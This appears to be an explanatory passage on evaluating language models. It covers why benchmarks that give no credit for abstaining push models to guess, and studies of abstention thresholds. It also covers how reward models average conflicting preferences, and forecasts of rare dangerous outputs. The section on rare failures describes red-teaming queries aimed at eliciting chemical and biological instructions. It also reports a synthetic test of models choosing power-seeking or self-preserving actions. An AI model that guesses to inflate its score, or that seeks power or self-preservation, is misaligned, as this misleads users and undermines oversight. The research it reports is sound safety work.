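To find out how often this happens, a developer needs to know how many of the facts people ask about are missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised an estimate based on the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose the text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two local officials once each. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so by Turing's estimate, about 20% of future mentions will be of people who have not appeared. A model that imitates the text will give dates for such people about as often as the text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

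For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version that did not include questions or the answer "I don't know".

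This minimum does not apply to every kind of fact. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so the bound allows a model to get them all right, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles usually appear several times too, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may represent these facts poorly, which would mean that the feasible set or the training result does not fit the task.

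The bound also does not apply to every language model. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so δ would be large. After pretraining, developers use examples, ratings and rewards to make a model more useful and truthful. This *post-training* can make the model less calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training. Pretraining therefore explains why models start producing falsehoods, but not why they still do so after post-training.

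### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this persistence to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so even a wild guess is worth making.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores zero, the expected score from answering is

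p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
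| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The hospital's threshold for flagging patients followed from the same reasoning. Giving one point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. If t is 0.75, a model that is 60% confident can expect only 0.6 points from answering, so it scores better on average by abstaining.

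The ranking of two older OpenAI models depends on the scoring rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of the argument, reports their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and did not answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses one point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. Both do worse than a program that never answers, which would score 0. When the instructions said to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining and not from knowing less.

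The same grading can discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues had four more capable models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Score at penalty 1 without the check | Score at penalty 1 with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
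| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when errors were penalized. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question. With open rubrics, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers used a different procedure for that case, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

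### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that no scoring rule can solve the problem of hallucination, because it comes from the *transformer*, the network design behind most language models. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns in text, has no representation of its own knowledge, and must always produce some output, so it cannot withhold an answer. They report that an external program prevented all false answers in their tests by checking claims against a structured store of facts and forcing the model to abstain when a claim failed.

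The part about withholding an answer is weak, since "I don't know" is itself a sequence of tokens. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have a usable signal of their own uncertainty. They asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The models' confidence in the first round predicted when they would abstain in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of alternative explanations such as the question's topic and wording.

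That correlation could still come from a common cause, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened. In Gemma 3 27B, they measured how the network's internal activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference while the model was answering made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. This is good evidence against the claim that nothing inside a transformer can guide abstention. It does not show that the signal is accurate enough to catch most falsehoods, and the prompt in these rounds strongly encouraged caution. An external check like Ackermann and Emanuilov's can help with the remaining falsehoods, but only for claims its store of facts covers.

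Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make a more mathematical objection in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. For any list of models that a computer could generate, they construct a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. They also use the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish running. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, so any model that always outputs either yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs.

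Both arguments show that no model can answer every question correctly, but they prove hallucination inevitable only if failing to answer counts as hallucinating. The halting argument allows only two outputs, neither of which is abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but maintains that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain.

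### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Open rubrics are useful only if models respond to them. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

Smaller models seem to respond to the wording of the prompt more than to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The 91% rate alone would therefore have given the false impression that the models were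 following the threshold.

Poor self-knowledge was only part of the reason, because the models also failed to apply the threshold when they did not have to estimate anything. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was right, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

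Training appears to work better than instructions at making models cautious about wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models hardly reacted to penalties stated in the prompt. The researchers then trained models by reinforcement learning with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, and varying λ changed how cautious the models became. Separate models for each λ did better than one model that had to adapt to the λ it was given. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

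A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating the probability that each answer is right and withholding answers whose estimates fall below the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. Moon found a clear advantage for this method at a threshold of 0.5. However, when Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at 0.75 than offering the model the words "I abstain". Like any estimates from a sample, these depend on the test questions resembling the calibration questions.

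### What changed in 2026

Grading has changed little despite the attention to this problem. Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply could score lower than one with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded abstention. On a four-choice test such as MMLU, random guessing earns an average of 0.25 points per question and abstaining earns nothing, even if no test question has leaked into the training data.

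Some developers have changed the scores they report or the behaviour they ask for. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Under this score, answering any question improves the expected result only if the model is more than 50% confident. That threshold is too low for a question about a lift's load limit and may be too high for a brainstorming session. OpenAI's December 2025 description of intended model behaviour ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it gives no numbers, so it doesn't settle whether a model should answer at 60% confidence.

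Changing the benchmarks would not be enough either. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that a new scoring rule directly affects the training reward only where developers also train on the benchmark. Kalai and colleagues reply, in effect, that benchmark scores still shape models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, algorithms and finished models. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and how a model might hedge.

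### Averaging over people who disagree

Many replies have no single right answer, so developers ask people which of two replies they prefer. They then train a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score, and train the language model to produce replies with high scores. In the usual version, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer reply A to reply B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

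where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training minimises the log loss of these predictions, averaged over everyone's comparisons.

Suppose 60% of people always prefer a brief reply to a certain kind of question and 40% always prefer a detailed one. If the reward model has no information about who is asking, it minimizes average log loss by predicting a 0.6 probability that the brief reply is preferred, so it scores the brief reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The scores would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose the brief reply 60% of the time, so they can't be used to tell whether people disagree or just have weak preferences.

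The next stage of training increases the imbalance. If it only maximises the score, everyone gets the brief reply. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the earlier odds of a brief reply by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). If the earlier odds were even and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1, so 98% of replies are brief although only 60% of people prefer them.

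The comparisons also leave out how much people care. If a brief reply benefits each person in the 60% majority by 1 unit and harms each person in the 40% minority by 5, because they cannot follow the instructions without the detail, the average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. The reward model still gives the brief reply the higher score, since each comparison records only which reply a person chose.

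With three or more replies, the result can even go against the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning combines different people's preferences in the same way as the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win across all pairings. Suppose a medium-length reply is added, and the 60% rank the replies brief, medium, detailed, while the 40% rank them medium, detailed, brief. The medium reply then wins the Borda count, even though 60% prefer the brief one.

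| Reply | Wins against brief | Wins against medium | Wins against detailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | | 60% | 60% | **60%** |
| Medium | 40% | | 100% | **70%** |
| Detailed | 40% | 0% | | **20%** |

If people compare every pair equally often, the medium reply gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer the brief one. That may be a reasonable compromise, but if the detailed reply is left out of the comparisons, the brief reply wins. The developer has therefore chosen, probably without meaning to, a voting rule whose outcome can depend on which replies are compared.

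Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that people may disagree, but it doesn't settle which reply to give. Minimising the worst group's loss would mean choosing between the brief and detailed replies by coin toss, so each group would get its preferred reply half the time. Asking the user how much detail they want could satisfy nearly everyone, because it supplies the missing input. That works for the length of a reply, but not where people disagree about what a model should do for other people.

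### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A model can have an excellent average score and still occasionally do something dangerous. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 random queries and finds no dangerous replies. As in the audits of small groups, the true rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.03%, the test would find no dangerous replies 5% of the time, yet a billion uses would produce about 300,000 of them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need to test about three million random queries without finding a dangerous reply.

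Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from a small test. A model's replies to the same query vary, so a query that produced a safe reply once may later produce a dangerous one. They call the probability that a query produces a dangerous reply its *elicitation probability*, p. A query with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.000001 will probably both pass a single trial, but the first is a much greater risk. Developers can estimate p by sampling many replies, or calculate the probability of a specific dangerous reply directly from the model's token probabilities.

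The next step is to estimate how the highest values of p grow with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues found that −ln p for the riskiest queries tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. The table gives an invented example, in which the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the last two are forecasts.

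| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 0.6% |

The developer also needs to know the chance of at least one dangerous reply across all queries, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over the queries, where p is each query's chance of getting a dangerous reply. This can be high even if no single query is likely to get one. With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance, it is 63%.

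Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on attempts to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the most serious errors because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

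Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific dangerous sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment counted any reply that contained a telltale keyword. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed one half. Another experiment varied the instructions that set up a model as, for example, a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely the worst set-up was to make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but the questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, so the answers may not match what a model would do in practice.

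A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for most purposes, but a forecast with that margin is far more informative than a test with no failures. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas going from 10,000 queries to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but people who want dangerous information will change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users will find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on real queries after release, which would let a developer update it as usage changes.
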